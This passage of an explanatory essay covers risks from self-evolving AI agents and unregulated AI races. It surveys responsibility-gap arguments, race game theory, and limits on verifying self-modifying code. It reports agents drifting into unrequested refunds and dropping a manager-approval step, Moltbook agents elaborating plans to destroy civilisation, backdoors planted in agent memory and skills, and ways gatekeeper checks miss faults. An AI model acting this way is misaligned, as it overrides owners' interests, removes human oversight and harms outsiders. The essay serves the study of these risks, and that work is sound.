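# Unregulated research on learning systems: the risk of uncontrolled development and the proposed safeguards

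## How learning systems change, and why an open field causes concern

A learning system is a program whose behaviour changes with data or experience, so its makers did not specify everything it does. Spam filters, chatbots and some lift controllers are examples. Anyone may build one, usually without a licence, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers have debated the consequences of that freedom since at least 2004. They worry that if anyone may build and release machines that learn and act on their own, some people will build them without adequate limits, and those machines will develop in ways nobody chose.

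In that claim, a limit is anything that restricts what a system may do or how it may change, such as a rule in training or a blocked network connection. Development is uncontrolled when there is a lasting change in what a system can or will do, and no responsible person chose or reviewed that change. Such a change may be harmless, and a system can do a lot of harm without changing.

### A refund desk, with rules and with learning

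A programmer can automate a shop's refunds entirely with written rules: if the customer has a receipt and bought the item in the last thirty days, pay; otherwise, refuse. The rules may be harsh, but they stay the same until somebody changes them, and anyone who wants to know why the program refused a refund can read the line responsible.

Now suppose the shop replaces the rules with an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. This one runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It talks to customers, issues payments, and keeps notes on past conversations and customers' ratings. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent can go wrong. Refunds and good ratings tend to occur together in its notes, so the agent learns the link and starts offering refunds to people who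 never asked for one, even though nobody attacked it or changed the policy. The paper calls this misevolution, meaning self-evolution that departs from what the designers intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

The refund agent is a self-evolving agent, meaning one that changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow from experience. Shao and colleagues write the change as a rule:

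θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

θ (theta) stands for everything in the agent that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the order of steps or the division of work among several agents. τ (tau) is the record of one task, a sequence of situations and actions from start to end. r is the feedback, which can come from outside, like a customer's rating, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The procedure f uses all three to produce the updated agent, θ'. The next task starts with that updated agent, so the rule repeats: θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). A note saved to memory on Monday therefore helps produce the record the agent learns from on Tuesday. In the old rule-based program, θ' always equals θ because nothing that happens at the counter changes the program.

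A designer controls θ' only indirectly, by choosing f. The aim is usually to maximise the total of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u normally measures performance. If u counts only ratings, the refund habit is not a malfunction, because it raises ratings, which is what f was chosen to do. The shop's interest in keeping its money counts only if somebody includes it in u or limits what the agent can do.

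### What can change after release

Changing the model means retraining it, which alters the very large set of numbers (its parameters) that determine its output. Memory, tools and workflow can all change after release without retraining. The refund agent can add a note to its memory, or write a small script for looking up orders and keep it as a tool. It can also drop the step where a manager approves large payments, if approval slows service and slow service earns poor ratings. After these changes, the model still has the same parameters as when the shop tested it.

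Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, tells practitioners that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool or to check that it has finished. The gains can be large. Jiang (2026), in *PILOT in the Loop*, built a system that turned procedures and failures from its own runs into reusable skills and memory, without changing either of the two models it used. Scores rose by 14.6 points with GLM-5.1 and by 12.4 points with Kimi-K2.6. The designer wanted these improvements, but an agent could pick up unwanted habits in the same way. Attackers can also exploit this process. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists one attack that lies dormant in an agent's memory and another that plants a lasting backdoor in the skills the agent extracts.

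How much a released agent keeps changing depends on its design. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares two systems that leave the model unchanged. Agent Workflow Memory uses experience collected beforehand and does not update its memory while in use. ReasoningBank evaluates its own performance after each task and adds selected experiences to its store, so its behaviour keeps changing as long as it runs. For a system like ReasoningBank, a safety test of the model covers only one of the four parts, and the results of a test of the whole agent apply to the agent as it was on the day of the test.

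*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines "self-evolving" fairly strictly: the change must come from the agent's experience, it must last and alter later behaviour, and the system must start some of its learning or exploration itself. A chatbot that answers in French for one conversation because a user asked does not qualify. The survey also describes fully autonomous self-evolution, with no human intervention, as an aspiration and not yet the norm. But the refund agent can drift without full autonomy if it has a memory that nobody reads.

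Engineers have ways to limit this kind of change. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside it. An update check is a test that a changed version must pass before it may run, and a rollback is a return to an earlier version after a change fails. The shop could test the agent every week with a hundred invented customers, some asking for money they aren't owed, and restore last week's memory if the agent pays too many of those. Researchers test systems in much the same way with harmful requests, and they call the share that a system declines its refusal rate.

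### What "open" and "irresponsible" mean

An open field is one that anyone may enter without a licence and in which people often publish their methods, code and models. Entry and publication are separate, since a company can train a model without anyone's permission and still keep it secret. Structural engineering is nearly the reverse case, because its textbooks are public but the law makes licensed engineers liable for the designs they sign off on, as Johnson (2014) points out in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*. Some areas of AI have similar controls. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators tend to require testing and certification before use where machines control physical processes, as self-driving cars do. But general-purpose agents can be used in almost any job, and rules written for one activity are not easily applied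 to others.

Because anyone may enter the field, the owner's nephew may build the refund desk's agent and switch it on this afternoon. He can start from published open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Some agents also search for new tools in public sources such as GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Shao and colleagues warn that this exposes the agents to code nobody has vetted. But openness also helped Shao and colleagues test self-training, because they used open-weight models that outsiders could examine before and after the change, and this work would have been harder in a closed field.

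"Irresponsible" here means leaving out known precautions, whatever the intent. The nephew who skips a spending cap because he is in a hurry is irresponsible in this sense, even if he means well. Missing a precaution that nobody has thought of yet is not irresponsible, but ignorance of a standard one is a poor excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, compares this to a driver who doesn't know the rule about red lights, runs one and crashes. The driver is still responsible for the crash, because knowing the rule is part of driving.

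### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the worry its standard philosophical form. The argument starts from ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and whoever runs it accordingly takes over control and, with control, responsibility. If the machine does something outside the manual (a candle explodes, say), responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. Learning upsets this arrangement, in steps:

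1. A person can justly answer for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot foresee.
3. The maker therefore cannot predict or control what the machine will do in a particular case. Neither can the operator, since no manual can list it.
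4. So neither of them can justly answer for it, and there is nobody else to ask. This is the responsibility gap.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because they do jobs too complex for fixed programs. Moral practice and law will have to deal with the gap.

One of the examples is a lift system in an office tower. It uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that strengthens behaviour earning a higher score. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but that doesn't rule out a long wait on a particular day. The manufacturer also can't remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial has to make some. Matthias saw the programmer's role shifting from "coder", who wrote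 every statement and could find every mistake, to "creator of software organisms". The nephew is in the second role, since he never wrote "offer refunds to people who have not asked" and the shop never ordered it.

The claim in step 2 has held up well, and the update rule above nearly restates it. Critics have mostly disputed step 1. Matthias had already conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell, but much of the later literature treats responsibility for selling as the main point.

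*The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), by Gianmarco Veruggio, reports on a project of the European Robotics Research Network to which more than 50 people contributed. They addressed the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not any ethics built into the robots, and urged precaution even where science has not fully established the harm. The roadmap also cites the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui's observation that some roboticists considered their work strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Without a licensing requirement, the field has no way to keep such researchers out.

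Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accepted the technical half of the gap argument and strengthened it. They examined a leading theory of machine learning, "probably approximately correct" learning. Where the theory applies, it guarantees that with high probability a system will learn a rule that is seldom wrong, but not that the rare mistakes will be mild. It also assumes that the examples come from a fixed source. That assumption would fail for the refund agent once word got round and a different sort of customer began to turn up.

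They still rejected the conclusion. Legal systems have long held people liable for things they did not control: parents for their children, owners for their pets, and factory owners for damage by their workers. The principle is roughly that whoever takes the profit also takes the losses. The gap therefore concerns moral blame at most, and a court can still decide who pays.

Johnson also disputes the moral half of the gap argument, which she says treats two separate decisions as one. People decide whether to release a machine they cannot control, and they also decide whether anyone will have to answer for it. The technology determines neither decision, so if a gap ever opens, it will be the result of human choices. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist while having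 one. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because he or she took a known risk.

This reply works for the refund desk. The nephew could not have known which customer would get money for nothing, but he could have foreseen that an agent with access to payments and the goal of getting good ratings might overpay. He is responsible for releasing it without a cap. The reply weakens as behaviour becomes more novel, and the handbook chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Even so, Sætra warns in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* that excusing designers too readily creates a moral hazard. If unpredictability absolves them, they gain by making their machines less predictable, and they will take more risks when others bear the consequences.

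Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that there are too many responsible people, rather than none, as Matthias held. On this view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they took all reasonable care. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck deserves no blame but owes the parents an explanation. For an autonomous lorry, software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users are all answerable, and dealing with so many people is difficult in practice.

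It is hard to assign responsibility for what today's agents do. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user still sets, from the means, which the agent now chooses. When a machine fails or a human agent misbehaves, the usual legal test is whether someone could foresee the risk and took precautions. But foreseeing the refund agent's mistakes requires knowing both the model's weaknesses, which only the company that trained it knows, and the customers, whom only the shop knows. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds the same problem in its case studies. The blame could fall on the developer of the framework, who gave an agent unrestricted power to run commands on a computer, or on the owner, the user or the deploying organisation. The paper concludes that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

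The responsibility gap matters even before any harm occurs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies it to software pipelines in which AI models write, defend and test the code, and observes that people make decisions differently when they expect to justify them later. If that is right, a developer who expects never to answer for an agent has one less reason to put limits on it.

### Three questions inside one claim

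Whether developers in an open, competitive field leave out limits depends on their incentives. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives a reason to expect that they will. It argues that in open marketplaces where agents combine parts from many suppliers, testing the combination benefits everybody but only the tester pays for it, so it is rational for each firm to spend nothing on testing unless a rule requires it. But firms also have customers and reputations to lose, and only evidence of what developers actually do can show which incentive is stronger.

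Whether learning systems without limits drift is a question about the systems themselves, so a laboratory can study it with a single agent and no competitors, by comparing the agent before and after it has learned. If such systems rarely drifted, careless developers would still be a nuisance, but they would not be producing uncontrolled development.

Even if the danger is real, the proposed remedies may not work. An update check can miss the one habit that matters, and a law can bind only the firms that were already careful. But a simple remedy can also be enough. At the refund desk, a cap of fifty pounds a day may be sufficient even if the nephew is careless and the agent is drifting.

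## What theory predicts about racing developers and self-changing systems

Suppose a second supplier is building a refund agent for the same shop, and the shop will sign with whoever delivers first. The nephew now has a reason to leave out the spending cap, because building and testing it takes an afternoon, and that delay may lose him the contract. Researchers have modeled races like this one as games with explicit payoffs. The games show the conditions under which a developer gains by cutting corners, though they can't show what real firms do.

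### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

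They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth e times the safety level. The same cut costs the team ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n if there are n teams. Gain and cost balance when

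safety level = μ / (e × n),

with a ceiling of 1. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals it is 80%. If the two rivals halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Less intuitively, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. This is a problem for an open field, where published models and leaderboards reveal how far along everyone is. But openness can also help, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust and so reduce enmity.

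Adding teams can raise or lower the danger, depending on the technology. In the version where each team knows only its own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. If μ is 5, which means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner among five is rarely weak.

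This model fits the refund desk badly. In the model, a disaster ruins everyone, including the team that caused it, so even a reckless team has a strong motive to be careful, whereas a supplier whose agent overpays only loses a customer.

### Two teams and a prize of 100

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) extended the race over multiple rounds and made each team bear its own losses. A team that works safely finishes in W rounds, at a cost of c per round. A team that works unsafely avoids that cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round the teams share a small market benefit b according to their speed, and the winner of the race takes a much larger prize B. A team that always works unsafely has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

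A simplified version keeps only the prize and the setback. Two teams race for a prize worth 100, and they share it if both are safe or both are unsafe. An unsafe team always beats a safe one, but if an unsafe winner then has a setback, the prize is lost.

| Setback risk | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_r = 0.3 | 50 each | unsafe team 70, safe team 0 | 35 each |
| p_r = 0.6 | 50 each | unsafe team 40, safe team 0 | 20 each |

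At a risk of 0.3, a team gets more by working unsafely whatever its rival does. It gets 70 rather than 50 if the rival is safe, and 35 rather than 0 if the rival is unsafe. Both teams therefore cut corners and end up with 35 each, when they could have had 50. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions on one side don't solve it, because a careful team gets nothing if its rival cuts corners.

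At 0.6, a team facing a safe rival now prefers to stay safe (50 against 40), while a team facing an unsafe rival still prefers to be unsafe (20 against 0). The outcome is stable if both teams are safe or both are unsafe, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either expects 25 from safe work and 30 from unsafe work, so without some assurance it will probably choose unsafe work. A credible agreement to stay safe could be enough here because neither team would gain by breaking it, whereas at 0.3 an agreement would need enforcement.

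### When regulation makes the racers worse off

Speed only decides who wins in the stripped-down version, but in the full model it also brings the prize sooner. Because payoffs are averaged per round, the prize is worth s times as much to an unsafe team. With s = 1.5, a value Han and colleagues use in their examples, and a risk of 0.3, two unsafe teams average 0.7 × 1.5 × 50 = 52.5 each. That is slightly more than the 50 they would each get by working safely, so a rule forcing both to be safe would leave both worse off. At a risk of 0.6, two unsafe teams average 30 each and a lone unsafe team averages 60, so the teams face a dilemma again and the rule would help them.

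The general result has two boundaries, which hold when the race is short enough for the prize to dwarf the benefits of each round. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But the players in this model learn by imitating whoever earns more, and safe work spreads more readily than unsafe work only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from adding what a team earns against each kind of rival. With a prize of 100, a safe team earns 50 + 0, and an unsafe team earns (1 − p_r) × s × (100 + 50).

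For s = 1.5, the boundaries lie at about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams work safely without regulation, so regulation changes nothing. Between the boundaries, everybody would gain from safe work but nearly everybody works unsafely, so regulation raises welfare. Below 0.33, teams benefit from haste even when everyone hurries, so regulation lowers welfare. The most important finding for an open field is that as more teams join a short race, the range that needs regulation grows and the range where teams work safely without it disappears, because one unsafe entrant is enough to take the prize from all the others.

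Long races can have the opposite problem, making teams too cautious. If the big prize is very far off, teams depend on the benefits of each round, and an unsafe team that is caught earns nothing in that round. With b = 4, c = 1, an even chance of detection and a setback risk of 0.2, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 1.2 each. But when a safe team competes with an unsafe one, the safe team earns 1.8 and the unsafe team 0.96. Imitation therefore leads every team to work safely, even though two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policy should encourage risk-taking.

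Whether a safety rule is beneficial overall depends heavily on whose benefits count. The model defines social welfare as the average benefit across developers. Making competitors share the setback does not move the boundaries for short races, but this still leaves out people who are not competitors, such as customers whose records leak. At a risk of 0.3 and s = 1.5, two teams together gain 105 by rushing and 100 by working safely. If the setbacks from rushing harm outsiders by more than 5 on average, a safety rule increases the total benefit to developers and outsiders, even though both developers lose by it.

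If h is the expected harm to outsiders as a share of the prize, the lower boundary falls to 1 − (1 + h)/s. The upper boundary does not change, because the teams don't bear this harm and so don't change their behaviour. The range that needs regulation therefore grows. The warning against regulating low-risk races is sound where developers bear the risk themselves, but much weaker for products that mostly endanger other people.

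The effect of regulation also depends on whether it punishes unsafe teams or rewards safe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them, or speed up other safe teams by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the team that takes it. In the model, punishment severe enough to halt both teams works throughout the range where regulation helps, because the unsafe team can no longer win the prize. But punishment can also suppress innovation where moving fast is worthwhile, a problem that rewarding safe teams avoids.

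These predictions depend on numbers nobody has. Han and colleagues used a model because data on the race were lacking, and a firm about to release an agent can rarely say whether its p_r is 0.2 or 0.5. The models suggest that competition can make careful people leave out limits and that more entrants often make this worse, though neither happens under all conditions. Experiments with human competitors can test whether people behave like the players in the models.

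### Accepting a change by proof or by test

The race models assign an unsafe team a single risk of a setback for the whole race, but a self-evolving agent takes a new risk with every update. Its overall risk therefore depends heavily on the checks a change must pass before the agent adopts it.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest standard for self-modification with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its designer supplies a utility function to maximise and axioms describing the hardware, the initial code and the surroundings. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The program makes a change only after proving that doing so now will bring more expected utility than searching further.

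Even this standard does not ensure that the goal is right. A Gödel machine that handles refunds and has ratings as its utility could prove that it should give money away. The proofs are also very hard to get. Nobody knows how to prove from axioms that a note a language model saves today will make it do better next month.

Builders of current agents therefore use test results to decide which changes to accept. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) defines the usual loop of attempts, scores and updates without assuming that each cycle improves the agent.

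Small risks add up under this arrangement. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a failure that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such failure in 100 independent updates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A check that catches nine failures in ten cuts the risk per update to 0.1% and the total to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 10%. That is a large improvement, but after 1,000 updates the total is back at 63%, and an agent that saves a note after every customer could reach 1,000 fairly quickly. To keep the total near 5% over that many updates, the check could miss only about one failure in 200. (The same sum applies to a hundred groups that each release one system.)

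This calculation depends heavily on failures being independent. If they cluster, the chance of at least one failure is lower for the same average rate. A blind spot in the check is more worrying, because an agent that keeps any change that raises its score and passes the check may end up with exactly the failures the check misses. The nine-in-ten figure would then no longer hold.

The calculation also treats every failure as permanent, but failures may be reversible. If each update has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and somebody finds and reverses each failure after ten updates on average, the agent spends about 9% of its time in a failed state, however long it runs. Rollback therefore matters even where the update check is poor.

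### Agents that learn only from each other

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and constant safety.

Isolation has an exact meaning in their argument. Let π* (pi-star) be the ideal distribution of outputs, the one human safety standards would favour, and let Θₜ be the state of all the agents at round t. The society is isolated if its next state depends on π* only through its present state. Whatever the agents know about human standards, they knew at the start. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

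I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. So the agents' information about human standards can never rise.

It can stay the same, however, so the inequality alone doesn't prove any decline. To argue for one, Wang and colleagues consider how the agents train in each round on N outputs sampled from their own current behaviour. A kind of output with probability p is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 37% for a one-in-a-thousand output and a thousand samples. They assume that when an output and everything similar to it are missing, its probability shrinks by some fixed fraction on average, apart from a small remainder. Under that assumption, rare safe behaviour, like the right response to a very unusual request, tends to become less likely.

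The paper's abstract calls the three-way combination impossible, but the formal result is weaker. It holds *if* training narrows the agents' behaviour until parts of the safe region become too rare to sample, and it then concludes that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades. The measure of safety is also odd. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)],

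where z runs over all possible outputs and Pₜ is the agents' current distribution. This grows whenever the agents stop producing something the ideal distribution contains. An agent that answered every request with the same harmless sentence would score terribly, although it would hurt nobody.

Isolation is also a hard condition to meet, because the argument stops applying once a system has even a crude outside check. The paper's first remedy is an outside verifier, which in its simplest form is a list of hard-coded rules. The argument never applied to the refund desk, because the customers' ratings come from outside. The desk's problem is that those ratings measure the wrong thing.

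Wang and colleagues looked for supporting evidence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion, "Crustafarianism", and others announced that they had joined and started drafting doctrine. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan and described this as academic exploration. Another agent repeated a stock compliment about "insightful architecture" several times in reply to a call for AIs to overthrow humanity. Agents also offered to improve a proposed compact machine language built on 256 logical symbols.

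These cases are vivid but weak evidence for the theorem. They are selected conversations, with no count of the threads in which agents objected, and agents can go along with a strange conversation without any lasting change. The classification is also harsh in places. When an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others gave sound advice by warning against using it and recommending that it be replaced, but the paper classifies the exchange as collusion.

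In a laboratory test, Wang and colleagues ran two closed systems built on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries in memory. They tested every round with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack meant to break refusals, and with 817 questions that measure truthfulness. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system lost resistance to the attack more slowly but lost truthfulness faster.

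Both systems got worse, as the theory predicts. But 3.6 is already a bad score, so the attack was working before any evolution began. Since both systems were isolated, comparing them can't separate the effect of isolation from the effect of further training in general.

### What a gatekeeper can and cannot know

Developers can avoid isolation by adding an outside check. Other impossibility results concern the check itself.

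Imagine a gatekeeper that reads each script the refund agent writes for itself and decides whether to admit it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asked whether two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, could sort every program correctly. The proof that they can't rests on three assumptions:

- The programs come from a language that can express any computation, with no bound on running time or memory.
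- The rules judge a program only by its visible behaviour.
- Every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

The argument goes back to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Consider a script that searches for a solution to a puzzle and steals money if it finds one. The script is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A set of rules that could certify every safe script of this kind could also certify every search that never ends, which Turing's result rules out.

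Testing doesn't solve this problem. Pérez-Acle wrote a program that performs a forbidden action once it finds a square number of at least a million. It passed every test shorter than 1,001 steps.

If a script ever empties the till, it does so at a definite step, so watching long enough will catch it, but no amount of watching can prove that a script that has behaved so far will never do it. For two other rules, "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", finite evidence can't confirm every violation either.

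A time limit helps. If scripts may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for T steps. It can't do this reliably any faster, because somebody could write a script that runs the gatekeeper's check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check predicts. If the check finishes before time runs out, its verdict on that script will be wrong. In the worst case, then, a check that is always right takes about as long as running the script in a sandbox.

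Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2%. A test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. The difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and ordinary programs rarely cause it. That is reassuring for a single script, but less so for an agent that has spent months keeping whichever scripts passed the gatekeeper and raised the agent's ratings, because that process can favour hidden faults without anyone intending it.

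### Whether safety survives the next update

A gatekeeper judges one program at a time, but the owner of a self-evolving agent wants to know whether a version that is safe today will stay safe after it changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models an update as a computable rule Φ (phi) that turns any program x into its successor Φ(x), and safety as a set P of acceptable behaviours.

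The theorem puts two main conditions on the update rule Φ. The successor's behaviour must depend only on what the present program does, not on how its code is written, and at least one acceptable program must have an unacceptable successor. The theorem also requires that a program which never answers anything counts as unacceptable and stays so after the update, although the proof also works with that condition reversed. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update leaves its status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for answering any non-trivial question about what programs compute, including whether a program keeps its status after the update.

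Gumbau Mezquita concludes more broadly that no algorithm can decide, given that a program is acceptable now, whether its successor will be, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Neither conclusion follows in general. In the paper's own example, acceptable programs answer every input, and the update turns any program into one that answers at most a single input, so it is immediately clear that an acceptable program's successor won't be acceptable.

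Because of the condition about damage, the theorem also doesn't apply to a system that can't produce an unacceptable successor. Suppose the fifty-pound cap sits in a payment system that the refund agent can't edit, and "acceptable" means paying out no more than fifty pounds a day. The agent can then change its manner, questions and scripts every day without ever having an unacceptable successor. The theorem concerns what an algorithm can certify in advance, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that it doesn't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe.

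The paper also considers having a second AI supervise the first. It argues that a supervisor able to audit a fully general system must itself be fully general, and so needs its own supervisor. This is a fair objection to the idea that supervision can guarantee safety, but it does not show that supervision fails to reduce risk.

### Proofs about restricted systems

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) prove that no program can decide whether an *arbitrary* AI is aligned, using a similar trick in which a model runs the verifier on itself and then contradicts it. But they argue that nobody has to build an arbitrary AI. A developer can start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which yields an unlimited number of systems that are safe by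 construction.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt, meaning that it always finishes in a finite number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this, because producing an output takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, all 2ᴸ inputs could in principle be checked, but this is infeasible in practice, so they suggest a filter. A judge function examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The filtered system always satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned.

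This then depends on having a judge, meaning a test of whether the system follows a given rule. A few lines of code can test "pay out no more than fifty pounds a day", but nobody has a test for "treat customers fairly". Melo and colleagues name this as the main practical difficulty.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle but can take too long to be feasible. No algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems, which a self-modifying AI might require because nobody knows what it will become. This is a good objection to certificates issued in advance, but it has much less force against the filter, which only inspects the network's output and doesn't predict how the network will change.

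Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain how a finite proof can cover infinitely many situations but a list of passed tests cannot, however clever the system that proposes the tests. In the title, Π₁ refers to a statement about every case ("this program has no fault"), and Σ₁ refers to a statement that some case exists ("this program has a fault").

A proof avoids the list by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the bad outcome. For the refund desk, the invariant is that today's total is at most fifty pounds. The total starts at zero, and the payment program rejects any payment that would take it over fifty. So the limit holds after any number of payments, and the proof requires no assumptions about the agent.

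Kang and Kim also list four risks that remain after such a proof. The program that checked the proof may have a bug. The mathematical theory behind it may be inconsistent, though few people worry about this. The definition may miss what people meant, as when the cap counts only cash and the agent starts handing out vouchers. Or the real system may differ from the one in the proof, perhaps because somebody left a second way to access the bank account. The last two seem by far the most likely in a small organization, and more mathematics won't fix either.

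### The cost of keeping a search under control

Restricting a system has a drawback, which is greatest when people want unexpected results from it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, discusses this problem in open-ended search, meaning algorithms that keep producing new things, as biological evolution does, instead of converging on one answer. The paper describes a tension between control and creativity and asks whether anyone can steer such a search predictably while keeping it productive. Limits tight enough to make every result foreseeable would also remove the reason for running the search.

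Pérez-Acle's work gives a rough idea, in a toy setting, of how many safe programs a gatekeeper might reject in order to keep out unsafe ones. A gatekeeper can work from a list that is easy to check, contains everything it must admit, and contains nothing forbidden, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Some operating systems do this with add-on programs, admitting only those they can prove safe. The simplest such list for safety includes only programs that contain no forbidden operation anywhere. Among all possible machines with three internal states, that list admitted 71.9% of the safe ones, and with five states only 47.3%. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it rejected a larger share of the safe ones as the machines grew.

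The trade-off is milder when the limit applies to actions and not to the search. The refund agent can still try any greeting and any order of questions under the cap. The trade-off is much harsher when people want new actions, such as an untried laboratory procedure, because an approved list can't contain a procedure that nobody has thought of yet.

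## Controlled experiments on competitors and on self-changing agents

In the race models, competitors respond to payoffs, or at least copy whoever earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave this way when small amounts of real money are at stake. Han also co-wrote several of the models.

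### A race between paid volunteers

They recruited volunteers online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid slightly more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

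Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafely in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

If both players stick to one choice throughout, their expected earnings in points are:

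| Maximum risk | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | unsafe player 109, safe player 5 | 61 each |
| 60% | 59 each | unsafe player 49, safe player 5 | 27 each |
| 90% | 59 each | unsafe player 12, safe player 5 | 7 each |

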